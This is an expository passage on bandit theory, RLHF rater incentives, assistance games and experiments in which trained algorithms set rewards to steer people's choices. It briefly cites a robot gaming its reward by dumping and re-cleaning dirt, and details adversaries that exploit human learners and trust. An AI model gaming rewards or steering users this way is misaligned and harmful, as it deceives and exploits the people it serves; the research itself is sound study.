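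This agrees with the earlier finding that RLHF is not strategyproof. Kleine Buening and colleagues define honest answers as random draws with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so raters can exaggerate their preferences by answering more consistently. They also study methods that estimate each rater's weights separately and then combine them. These methods measure how strongly a rater feels only by how consistently the rater answers, and a strong claim about one feature can outweigh other raters' preferences about another. Pooled RLHF in the deterministic limit instead counts votes, so raters cannot misreport how strongly they feel.

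In the example with *a* and *b*, the first rater really prefers *b*. In the limit it would vote for *b*, the second rater would vote for *a*, and the model would choose each half the time. Neither rater could gain by lying. But the average total reward would be 0.875, whereas always choosing *a* would give 1.

The impossibility result also still holds. It concerns choices among three or more outputs, while the later paper evaluates the model on choices between two, for which strategyproof voting is easy. Even then, Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can yield an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total reward. The worst cases resemble the skewed population above, in which a large majority with weak preferences overrides a minority with strong ones.

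No such extreme case appeared in four sets of real choices, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and answers from language models. Random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best total in these sets, though it left some people worse off than random choices would have.

### Careless raters

A paid rater who compares answers all day may have no stake in how the model turns out, and seems more likely to be tired than strategic. The theory offers little evidence either way. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that raters might promote narratives they favour, but give no data on how often this happens. The four data sets contain real people's choices, but Wojtowicz and colleagues assume those choices are sincere.

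A careless rater who answers at random does less harm than one who lies. If nine raters always choose A and the tenth tosses a coin, pooled RLHF chooses A 95% of the time, compared with 90% if the tenth always chooses B. Random answers also tend to cancel out as data accumulate, while a liar's answers continue to bias the result in the same direction.

However, using the median to protect against liars can make careless raters more harmful. A rater who answers at random appears to have weights close to zero. If three raters give a feature a weight of 1 and four answer at random, the average is still clearly positive, at about 0.43, but the median is close to zero and its sign may be random.

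Many careless raters may also share a habit, such as preferring the longer answer. None of them is trying to gain anything, so a strategyproof rule passes the bias on to the policy. VCG payments don't correct it either, because a rater who doesn't care about the result still has no reason to read more carefully. A scheme by Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan (2024), which Kleine Buening and colleagues describe, comes closer to addressing this problem. It tries to identify the most accurate rater over time and adjusts the raters' weights accordingly.

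For hired raters, then, checking accuracy is probably more useful than making the rule strategyproof. That may change when the policy will affect the raters themselves, as Kleine Buening and colleagues assume. Such raters have a reason to exaggerate, and if there are only a few, each has enough influence to make exaggerating worthwhile.

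## Indifferent and friendly reward sources, and the cost of misjudging them

Taking the median rating protects against raters who lie, but it can do worse than the average when raters are merely careless. Similarly, a bandit learner that prepares for a hostile reward source may earn less than it could have if the source is indifferent or friendly. Savage thought plain minimax too pessimistic, but how much reward a learner loses by being pessimistic depends heavily on the algorithm.

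### What caution and trust cost

Suppose each of two arms gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the learner plays 100,000 rounds. An indifferent source rewards arm 1 with probability 0.4 and arm 2 with probability 0.6. A hostile source must reward exactly one arm each round, but it knows the learner's rule and chooses which one. The table compares a learner that picks an arm by tossing a fair coin every round, one that tries each arm 200 times and then sticks with the one that gave more reward, and one that uses Exp3.

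| Expected total reward | Indifferent source | Most hostile source |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Trial, then commitment | about 59,960 | 0 |
| Exp3 | at least 59,473 | at least 49,473 |

Always playing arm 2 would yield 60,000 from the indifferent source, 10,000 more than the coin. The trial yields only 40 less than always playing arm 2, but a hostile source can leave that learner with nothing, as it can any deterministic learner. Compared with the trial, Exp3 yields at most 487 less if the source is indifferent and at least 49,473 more if it is hostile. Trusting the source enough to use the trial can therefore give a higher expected reward than Exp3 only if the chance of hostility is below about 1%.

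Exp3's caution is a bigger disadvantage in longer games. Its regret bound rises tenfold, from 527 for 100,000 rounds to about 5,270 for ten million. When the reward laws are fixed, regret needs to grow only as log *T*. The lower bound of Lai and Robbins, for algorithms that do well under every fixed law, rises from about 28 to about 40 in this example over the same range.

The logarithm comes from how often the learner has to check the arm that looks worse. Let Δ be the gap between the two arms' average rewards. To keep its chance of error in round *t* to about 1/*t*, the learner needs on the order of (ln *t*)/Δ² observations of that arm. It can collect them by playing the arm with probability 1/(Δ²*t*) in round *t*, because these probabilities add up to about (ln *T*)/Δ² over *T* rounds. Each such play loses Δ in reward on average, so the total expected loss is of order (ln *T*)/Δ. Checking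 the arm less often would reduce this loss but leave too great a risk of settling on the wrong arm.

This rate is not useful when the gap is tiny. With the earlier gap of 0.0025, (ln *T*)/Δ is about 4,600, but a learner that always played the worse arm would lose only 250.

### One algorithm for both cases

In 2012, Sébastien Bubeck and Aleksandrs Slivkins proposed an algorithm that starts by assuming fixed laws and keeps testing that assumption. If the rewards stop fitting it, the algorithm switches permanently to a method for adversarial rewards. A refined version achieves the best rate under fixed laws, but it loses a logarithmic factor against an adversary and must know the length of the game. Other researchers added exploration to Exp3, and by 2017 this had reduced the regret under fixed laws to order (log *T*)².

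Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, achieved both rates with an algorithm that never tests the source. It estimates losses as Exp3 does and keeps a running total *L̂*ᵢ for each arm, but it converts the totals into probabilities with a different formula:

*p*ᵢ = 4/(η(*L̂*ᵢ − *x*))².

Here η is 2/√*t* in round *t*, and *x* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula comes from regularising the learner's choice with Tsallis entropy, which is related to the Shannon entropy used in Exp3.

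When the arms' reward distributions are fixed, the worse arm's total loss exceeds the better arm's by about Δ*t* after *t* rounds. The learner then plays the worse arm with probability roughly 4/(2Δ√*t*)² = 1/(Δ²*t*), which is the rate at which it should be checking that arm. With a gap of Δ = 0.2, this probability is 1/400 after 10,000 rounds. By the same rough calculation, exponential weights with the same η would give the arm a probability below 10⁻¹⁷.

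The proof uses one inequality for both kinds of source. For two arms, let *p*ₜ be the expected probability of playing the worse arm in round *t*. Apart from smaller terms, the regret *R* is at most Σₜ *c*√(*p*ₜ/*t*) for some constant *c*. Since *p*ₜ is at most 1, this is never more than 2*c*√*T*, whatever the source does. Under fixed laws, *R* also equals Σₜ Δ*p*ₜ. Writing *R* as 2*R* − *R* and using the inequality for the first part and the equation for the second gives

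*R* ≤ Σₜ [2*c*√(*p*ₜ/*t*) − Δ*p*ₜ].

Whatever *p*ₜ is, the term in brackets is at most *c*²/(Δ*t*), so the sum is of order (ln *T*)/Δ. A high *p*ₜ would make the first bound large, but it would also make the subtracted regret large.

In the two-arm example, Zimmert and Seldin's theorem bounds the regret of Tsallis-INF by about 351 when the source is indifferent, with fixed reward distributions, and by about 1,790 when it is an adversary. For ten million rounds, the bounds are about 461 and 17,890. Exp3 has a smaller bound against an adversary in this example, so the gain from Tsallis-INF appears in long games with an indifferent source.

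The logarithmic bound requires a single best arm, although Zimmert and Seldin found no sign in simulations that ties hurt performance. Both bounds compare the learner with the arm that is best on average over the randomness, not with the best arm in each run. Peter Auer and Chao-Kai Chiang proved in 2016 that an algorithm with the optimal rate when reward distributions are fixed cannot also have the optimal high-probability bound against an adversary.

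A learner that assumes fixed reward distributions can do badly even when the reward source isn't hostile. In one of Zimmert and Seldin's simulations, the best arm was always better than the others by the same amount, but all the arms' average losses rose or fell together at increasingly long intervals. Regret grew almost in proportion to *T* for UCB1 and for Thompson sampling, which plays each arm with the probability that it is the best given the data so far. These methods compare averages that may come from different periods, so a good arm can look bad because the learner played it mostly when all losses were high. Tsallis-INF was almost unaffected. With fixed loss distributions, Thompson sampling had the lowest regret, and that of the better version of Tsallis-INF was nearly as low.

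The same approach handles partly corrupted rewards. When the total corruption *C* is large, it adds regret of order √(*C* ln *T*/Δ) for Tsallis-INF. This is consistent with the earlier result that damage must grow linearly with *C*, because Zimmert and Seldin measure regret on the altered rewards, while the earlier result is about regret on the true ones.

Zhao and Tan (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits*, extend the idea to arms with known features, where an arm's expected loss is a weighted sum of its features, so trying one arm can provide information about another. Suppose two drugs differ by 0.001 in expected loss because one contains slightly more of some ingredient. A third drug with a lot of that ingredient may be clearly worse than both, but a few trials of it can show whether the ingredient helps. Learning which arm is best can therefore add far less regret than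 1/Δ suggests. Zhao and Tan's algorithm uses this under fixed laws and keeps regret of order √*T* against an adversary. They also prove that corruption can still add √(*C*/Δ) to the regret, up to order √*T*, in problems where getting this information adds little regret.

### Sources that respond to a strategy

These algorithms cover indifferent and hostile sources but make no attempt to benefit from a friend. Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, put all three kinds on one scale, according to how the source responds to the probabilities with which the learner chooses its actions. The source has a baseline distribution *Q* over its moves and shifts to

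*P*(*z*) ∝ *Q*(*z*) exp(β*U*(*z*)),

where *U*(*z*) is the learner's expected reward if the source makes move *z*. A positive β makes the source friendly, a negative β makes it adversarial, and β = 0 makes it indifferent. The size of β determines how far the source moves from its baseline. This is the best reply of a player with a KL penalty, so the model extends Ortega and Lee's imagined adversary to friends.

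Ortega and Legg illustrate the scale with four two-armed bandits that place a single prize each round, with a baseline of 0.4 for arm 1 and 0.6 for arm 2. One learner tosses a coin for 1,000 rounds, and another plays arm 1 for 500 rounds and then arm 2 for 500. The formula gives these average rewards per play:

| Bandit | β | Coin: arm 1, arm 2 | Fixed plan: arm 1, arm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, indifferent | 0 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.60 |
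| B, friendly | 1 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.64, 0.80 |
| C, adversarial | −1 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.20, 0.36 |
| D, very adversarial | −2 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.08, 0.17 |

A learner that always plays arm 2 averages 0.80 with the friend and 0.17 with the worst adversary, bandit D. A learner that flips a coin averages 0.50 with all four bandits. Treating the friend as an enemy therefore loses 0.30 a round, and treating bandit D as a friend loses 0.33. Flipping a coin also gives the source no preference to respond to, so the learner cannot tell the four bandits apart and will never find out if its source is friendly.

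Low ordinary regret doesn't ensure that the learner earns as much as it could from a friendly source either. If the learner plays arm 1 more than about 70% of the time, bandit B puts the prize there more often than not, so arm 1 becomes the better choice. The learner can settle on arm 1, earn 0.64 a round and have no ordinary regret, although it would earn 0.80 a round if it moved to arm 2 and stayed there.

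A friendly source can also change which arm is worth choosing. Ortega and Legg gave four arms roughly normal reward distributions, in which the arms with higher means had lower variances. When the source was close to indifferent, the best strategy was to play the arm with the highest mean. As the source became friendlier, the best strategy shifted to the more variable arms, because shifting a broad distribution incurs a smaller KL penalty. If the learner always plays an arm whose rewards follow an untruncated normal distribution with variance σ², a friendly source raises that arm's mean by βσ². With β = 0.5, the mean of an arm with variance 1 rises from 0.2 to 0.7, and the mean of an arm with variance 4 rises from −0.2 to 1.8.

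The learner can test whether a source reacts by playing the same arm under different strategies. If arm 2 returns 0.60 when a coin selects it and 0.80 when the learner always plays it, the source's move must depend on the strategy as well as the action. Ortega and Legg express this dependence as the mutual information between the strategy and the source's move, given the learner's action, which is zero for a source that does not react. A learner can also estimate β by Bayesian inference and play the best response to the estimate.

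Both methods assume that the source's rule stays the same. If it doesn't, an indifferent source whose rewards happen to drop when the learner changes strategy will look hostile. A hostile source that expects a test can behave well until the test ends. The estimate also describes only how the source reacts, so a source that gives everyone generous rewards without reacting has β = 0 and counts as indifferent.

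### Assistance games

A friendly reward source may know what the learner should do but be unable to tell it directly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a Markov game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), which depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter θ. Only the human knows θ, so the robot has to infer it from the human's actions. Researchers now call such models *assistance games*.

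In their example, θ is the value of a paperclip and 1 − θ the value of a staple. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot starts with a uniform prior over θ from 0 to 1. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips. The robot infers that θ is above one-half, estimates it at 0.75 and makes 90 more, for a total value of 47.84. If the human instead makes one of each to show that the two are worth nearly the same, the human's items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 3.2 more than 90 paperclips, and the total rises to 51.

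One of each is the better choice when θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that assumes it is watching an expert at work may therefore misread a human who is teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best joint plan generally does not have the human act as an expert would alone. They also show how to find that plan by solving a single-player problem, in which a coordinator gives both players their policies before the human learns θ. This problem is still hard to solve, although *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents an approximate method for an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward parameters.

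### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

Real partners may have no one to coordinate them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who must learn to work together over *T* rounds. In each round, the human sees one of *N* possible preferences and acts. The assistant sees only that action and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. The preference may change from round to round, but Nature fixes the sequence before play begins.

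*Assistance regret* compares the pair's total reward with that of the best pair of fixed policies, where one policy maps preferences to human actions and the other maps those actions to responses. Just 5 preferences, 4 human actions and 5 responses give 640,000 such pairs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms that earn at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best total, minus an amount that grows more slowly than *T*. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction.

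The 63% comes from a covering problem. The assistant has one response for each human action, and each response suits some preferences. Choosing a few responses that together suit as many preferences as possible is a well-known hard problem. Each added response helps less as the others cover more, and methods that exploit these diminishing returns can guarantee 63% of the optimum.

The human runs an algorithm that plans for both players, then plays the human's half of the plan. The assistant runs a separate learning algorithm for each human action and gradually finds the matching responses. The assistant has to learn again each time the plan changes, so the human's algorithm changes it only about √*T* times. An assistant that tracks *s* changes has regret of order √(*Ts*), which here is *T*^(3/4). The regret improves to order √*T*, apart from logarithmic factors, if the players agree beforehand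 on a code in which a string of human actions encodes the assistant's new policy.

These guarantees fail if Nature can react to past play. Suppose the assistant earns 1 for naming the human's preference, but there are *N* preferences and the human has only *N* − 1 signals. After *T* rounds, the least common preference has appeared at most *T*/*N* times, so a code that gives every other preference its own signal would have earned at least (*N* − 1)*T*/*N*.

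During play, Nature can always find a preference that the pair will convey with probability at most one-half. If each of the first *N* − 1 preferences gets through with a higher probability than that, each must have a signal that the assistant reads correctly more than half the time. No two preferences can share such a signal, so these preferences use up all the signals. The assistant will then read any signal as the last preference less than half the time, and Nature chooses that one. The pair earns at most *T*/2 on average, so its regret is at least

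(*N* − 1)*T*/*N* − *T*/2 = (*N* − 2)*T*/(2*N*).

For *N* = 5 this is 0.3*T*, or 30,000 over 100,000 rounds.

The players fail even though they want the same thing and both may randomise. In the two-box game, a private random draw was enough to protect the learner. Here the human and the assistant must both be unpredictable to Nature, but their choices also have to match. If they keep to one code, Nature picks the preference that code leaves out. If they randomise separately, they will often use different codes. With a shared random draw that Nature could not see, the pair could leave out a randomly chosen preference each round and succeed 80% of the time when *N* = 5. The proof rules this out by assuming that the two players choose independently given the history.

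### Teachers and changing aims

A well-meaning teacher can look exactly like an adversary. Suppose a music teacher wants a pupil to practise both scales and pieces, and praises whichever the pupil has been neglecting. A pupil who practises only one gets little praise, just as a predictable learner gets little from bandits C and D. Ortega and Legg's measure would give this teacher a negative β. The pupil should mix scales and pieces whether the teacher is friendly or hostile, but a pupil who takes the teacher for an enemy may ignore the praise and fail to learn from it how to improve.

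Teachers can also reward the wrong thing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns a reward for cleaning up dirt, so it repeatedly dumps and cleans up the same dirt. Low regret makes this worse, because the robot is then good at collecting the reward. A robot in an assistance game would treat the reward as evidence of what its owner wants. That helps only if the robot's model of its owner is roughly right. The owner may also misjudge the robot, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the human's best action depends on what the robot currently believes.

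People may be friendly to the assistant without being friendly to one another. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) considers several people who demonstrate their preferences by choosing arms, after which a robot maximises the sum of their payoffs. Each person may gain by misleading the robot, as strategic raters do. But a false demonstration means choosing an arm the person doesn't like, which makes lying less attractive.

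Changing preferences are manageable if the changes don't depend on the learner. In the model of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the guarantee holds even if the human's preference changes every round, because the human sees the current preference and can signal it. The guarantee doesn't cover an assistant that influences what people want. The 0.3*T* result concerns preferences that change in the most damaging way possible, whereas people who come to like what they are given may be easier to satisfy. But then the comparison with the best fixed policies is in doubt, because different policies would have led to different preferences.

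## Experiments in which an algorithm sets the rewards of human learners

Researchers can't read a person's learning rule to predict how they will respond, as they can with Exp3 or UCB. Since 2019, they have tested whether an algorithm can still steer people, using either a model of how people learn or an intuition about it. Most of this work uses the same simple task.

### A hundred choices and fifty rewards

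*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) describes a two-armed bandit task for people. A participant makes 100 choices between two options and learns after each one whether it earned a reward, but is never told what the other option would have given. The designer of the rewards wants the participant to choose one option, the target, as often as possible. The designer must assign exactly 25 rewards to each option, so neither is better overall and only the timing of the rewards can favour the target. A trial may have a reward on one option, on both or on neither.

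The designer doesn't care how much the participant earns, so this is a self-interested source, although researchers often call it an adversary.

One simple schedule puts the target's rewards in the first 25 trials and the other option's in the last 25, on the theory that first impressions last. Dan and Loewenstein call this kind of reasoning *choice architecture*, a term they take from the economist Richard Thaler. Their alternative, *choice engineering*, uses a quantitative model of the learner to search the roughly 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible schedules for the one that should work best.

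They tried both approaches on a simulated learner that used Q-learning. In a task without states, Q-learning keeps an estimate of each option's reward and moves the chosen option's estimate part of the way towards each new outcome. It then favours the option with the higher estimate. Some schedules were fixed in advance, while in others a neural network set each trial's rewards in response to earlier choices. The table shows how often the simulated learner chose the target, compared with 50% by chance.

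| Basis of the schedule | Fixed in advance | Responds to choices |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, the right model | 64% | 70% |
| First impressions | 55% | not tested |
| CATIE, a different model | 53% | 52% |

A good model clearly helped, but a wrong one did slightly worse than the simple plan. This matters for steering people because every model of human learning is wrong to some extent.

### An adversary trained on a model of people

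In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used a neural network to infer people's learning rule instead of choosing a formula for it. Their method has three stages.

1. Fit a small recurrent network to the choices that 484 people made in this task when no adversary was involved. The network has ten internal units, which it updates after every choice and outcome, and it predicts the probability of each option on the next trial.
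2. Train a second network, the adversary, against the first. On each trial the adversary rewards the target, the other option, both or neither. It receives a reward of its own whenever the simulated person chooses the target, so it is a reinforcement learner too.
3. Let the adversary set the rewards for new people, while the first network follows their choices and keeps the adversary informed.

The second stage uses simulated people because training the adversary takes hundreds of thousands of steps, far more than an experiment with real people could provide. In the third stage, the adversary fixes both options' rewards before each choice, as in bandit theory.

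The 157 new participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the simulated person. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the gap may partly reflect differences between the people who supplied the training data and those in the test. They also repeated the first two stages with data from a Q-learning algorithm. The resulting adversary got the real Q-learner to choose the target 73.4% of the time, without any information about which algorithm it faced.

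The adversary's main tactic is to assign rewards to the other option when the person is unlikely to find them. If the predicted probability that the person will choose the target is 90%, a reward on the other option has only a 10% chance of being found, but it still counts towards the required 25.

In one simulation, the adversary first rewarded the target on every trial. Once the simulated person was choosing the target consistently, the adversary rewarded it only occasionally, which saved rewards for later and hardly affected the choices. Meanwhile, it used up the other option's rewards. When the person chose the other option, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. In another simulation, the person tended to return to the target after an unrewarded try of the other option, so the adversary assigned a reward to the other option immediately after each such try.

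The adversary for Q-learning instead gave the target a few rewards and the other option none in the first half, which kept the probability of choosing the target at about 70 to 80%. A Q-learner updates its estimate only for the option it chooses, so a modest estimate for the target is enough to keep the learner favoring it if the other option has never given a reward. Towards the end, the adversary had to assign the other option's 25 rewards, so it rewarded the target more often to offset them.

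### Errors and trust

In Dezfouli and colleagues' second experiment, the adversary controlled only the order of the signals people saw, not their rewards. In each of 350 trials, participants had to press a key when they saw a common signal and do nothing when they saw a rare one. The adversary had no access to their responses. The researchers trained it on a model of 770 people and tested it on 139 others, who made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. These averages exclude anyone who made 32 or more errors.

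The adversary put more of the rare signals near the end, where people in the training data had made more mistakes. It still spread them out, presumably because a cluster of rare signals would have made people more alert.

The third experiment was a ten-round trust game. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and can send any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee can return any part of the tripled amount. The investors were people and the trustee was an algorithm, so the algorithm's repayments determined what each person learned about investing. In data from 232 people whose trustee repaid at random, investors usually sent more after a larger repayment.

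Dezfouli and colleagues trained one trustee to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, then sharply reduced its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. When it played with 209 new people, it earned significantly more than the random trustee had.

They trained another trustee to make the two players' total earnings equal. If a person invested 10 units, for example, the trustee received 30 and could return 10, which left both with 20. The trustee can't equalise the earnings when the investment is below 5, because the investor keeps more than 15 and the trustee receives less than 15. So it repaid generously in the early rounds to encourage larger investments. In a test with 155 new people, the gap in earnings was significantly smaller than with either of the other trustees. The training method was the same for both objectives, so a reward source can use it to pursue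 a fair result or to exploit people.

### Two claims to have won one competition

Dan and Loewenstein's 2019 article also announced a contest, the Choice Engineering Competition. In its *static* track, entrants submitted a schedule fixed in advance. In the *dynamic* track, they submitted a program that could respond to each participant's choices. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people, each of whom faced a single entry. To find the best entry without using too many participants on poor ones, they used a bandit algorithm, which assigns more participants to the entries that have done best so far.

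Two 2025 papers in *Nature Communications* appear to disagree about which approach worked best. The organisers' paper, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025), reports that choice engineering was the most successful. According to Hebrew University's press release *Beyond intuition* (2025), the most effective schedule used CATIE, which combines several behavioural tendencies, including inertia and exploration. But *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reports that its algorithm, RaCaS, beat every other entry. RaCaS is based on a psychological idea, without a quantitative model, and people facing it chose the target 69.8% of the time.

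The explanation is probably that the papers concern different tracks. RaCaS was a dynamic entry. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a 2023 preprint by the organisers that describes the static track, and the organisers' claim makes sense if it is also about that track. The CATIE schedule would then have been the best static entry, while RaCaS won the dynamic track and did better than every static entry.

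Neither win shows whether models or intuitions are better for steering people. RaCaS beat the best static schedule by about five percentage points. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, letting a schedule respond to choices added six points with the same model. The extra information that dynamic entries receive may therefore explain RaCaS's lead. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, which was also dynamic and used a quantitative model, reached 70% in the same task, though outside the competition and with different people.

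In the static track, a schedule designed by intuition may have done nearly as well as the winning model. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the algorithm's designers, reports that the team's best static schedule reached about 64% and did not differ significantly from the winner. The team had put the target's rewards early and many of the other option's rewards where people seemed unlikely to switch, such as just after a reward. Hebrew University states that the CATIE schedule did significantly better than entries that relied on intuition alone. Both statements could be true if the university compared CATIE with those entries as a group.

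### The pull of a pattern

The idea for RaCaS, short for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick", came from informal tests of the static schedules. According to *Behind RaCaS*, colleagues who tried them kept saying that they had worked out the logic. The designers wondered whether a feeling of understanding the pattern could itself keep people choosing the target.

RaCaS first rewards every second choice of the target, then every third, every fourth and, by the middle of the session, every fifth. After that the intervals shorten again. If the participant chooses the other option, the sequence pauses until they return to the target. After ten unrewarded choices in a row, the algorithm switches to an easier pattern. RaCaS assigns rewards to the other option only on trials when the target also has one, or at the end of the session.

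A total of 262 people faced the team's two nearly identical entries. They chose the target 70.4% of the time with one and 69.2% with the other. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues conclude that people value regularity for its own sake, and that models in which people learn only from rewards may be incomplete.

The results are weak evidence for that conclusion because the target also gave participants more rewards per choice. On average, about three-quarters of the rewards they found came from the target, although they chose it only 70% of the time. Someone who cared only about rewards would also have had reason to prefer it. Q-learning has no mechanism for seeking patterns, yet Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary got it to choose the target 73.4% of the time.

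A better test would compare RaCaS with an algorithm that hides the other option's rewards equally well but rewards the target at irregular intervals. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues also recommend experiments that vary how regularly rewards arrive. They acknowledge that their study can't distinguish a preference for predictability from a feeling of control or a dislike of risk.

It is also unclear how well RaCaS would work outside the laboratory. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues contrast its effect of 1.16 standard deviations with the average effect of nudges, which a meta-analysis put at only 0.04 after correcting for publication bias. But RaCaS controlled the results of 100 consecutive choices, whereas a typical nudge, such as making organ donation the default, changes how someone sees a single choice. The rewards in the competition were also worth only one cent each, so participants had little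 to gain by thinking hard.

### What participants lost

People facing RaCaS found about 25.4 rewards on average, about the same as the 25 they could have expected from tossing a coin. People facing the other algorithms averaged at least 28.6, so RaCaS cost a typical participant three or four cents.

Its participants earned more if they divided their choices fairly evenly. Those who chose the target between 40% and 60% of the time found 28 rewards on average, while the rest found 24.6. Until the final trials, participants lost nothing by sticking with the target, because the other option had a reward only when the target did too. But many of the other option's rewards were still left at the end, and people who kept following the pattern missed them. People who had often interrupted the pattern probably also had more of the target's rewards left for the final trials, so almost any choice would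 have earned them something then.

These earnings can be compared directly with the theorems about regret, because each option has exactly 25 rewards whatever the participant does. Always choosing the same option therefore earns 25, so ordinary regret and policy regret both equal 25 minus the participant's earnings. By this measure the average participant had no regret, even under RaCaS.

That doesn't show that people learn as Exp3 does, because choosing by coin flip also gives no regret on average in this task. Exp3's guarantee is also weak over so few rounds. For two arms and 100 rounds, its regret bound is about 17, so it guarantees only about 8 rewards on average.

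Low regret also doesn't limit how often someone chooses the target, since a person who always chose it would have zero regret. The theorem that an attacker can steer a learner with changes of order log *T* doesn't apply here, because it relies on making the target look better throughout, which the rule that each option gets 25 rewards prevents. The source therefore has to depend on how people respond to recent outcomes.

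An algorithm can't steer someone who chooses by tossing a coin, but most people did better than a coin-tosser. Under the other algorithms, they found at least 3.6 more rewards on average than a coin-tosser would. They did this by responding to what they found, which also made it possible to steer them.

### What simple reward models miss

Dezfouli and colleagues provide the best evidence that people aren't simple Q-learners. They tested each of their two adversaries against both fitted networks, and the table shows how often each network chose the target.

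| Adversary trained on | Network fitted to Q-learning | Network fitted to people |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| People | 55.2% | 76.4% |

In simulations, each adversary lost most of its effect against the learner it was not trained on. The adversary trained on the network model of humans also worked on real people, so the network must have captured something about people that Q-learning leaves out.

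In *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues (2025) argue that always moving an estimate the same fraction of the way towards the new outcome may be too simple a rule, and use algorithms to search for better equations. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) question the assumption that a few running totals can both summarise past rewards and determine the next choice. They combine neural networks with conventional models to study the role of memory.

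Both proposals still explain choices by past rewards, but with more complicated rules. They offer an alternative to Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' view that people want regularity as well as reward. A person might notice, remember and follow a pattern only because it predicts the next reward.

A reanalysis presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 suggests that steering mainly affects how people respond when they receive no reward. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted networks with only four internal units to behaviour in the bandit and key-pressing tasks. They then looked for each network's *fixed points*, where its preference stops changing if the same choice and outcome keep recurring. *Characterizing attractor geometry in human decision making via low-dimensional RNNs* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2024) had also used small networks to study human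 choices in this way.

In the bandit task, the fixed point for unrewarded choices of one option moved from −0.24 to 1.11 in log-odds (from a probability of 44% to 75%). George and colleagues found no significant change in the fixed points for rewarded choices. This pattern fits the tactics of both RaCaS and the trained adversary, under which people learn that a few failures on the target don't mean they should leave it. But a network fitted to choices made under different rewards may have different fixed points even if people's learning rule hasn't changed.

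George and colleagues also propose detecting manipulation by fitting a small network to each user's choices and checking whether this fixed point has moved outside its normal range. They report that a person's baseline fixed point predicts their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60, and that 36% of people resisted. Confirming this would require following the same people before and during manipulation, whereas Dezfouli and colleagues trained and tested their adversary on separate groups. The method could also raise false alarms, since an app that rewards users rarely but predictably might move the fixed point without anyone intending to steer them.
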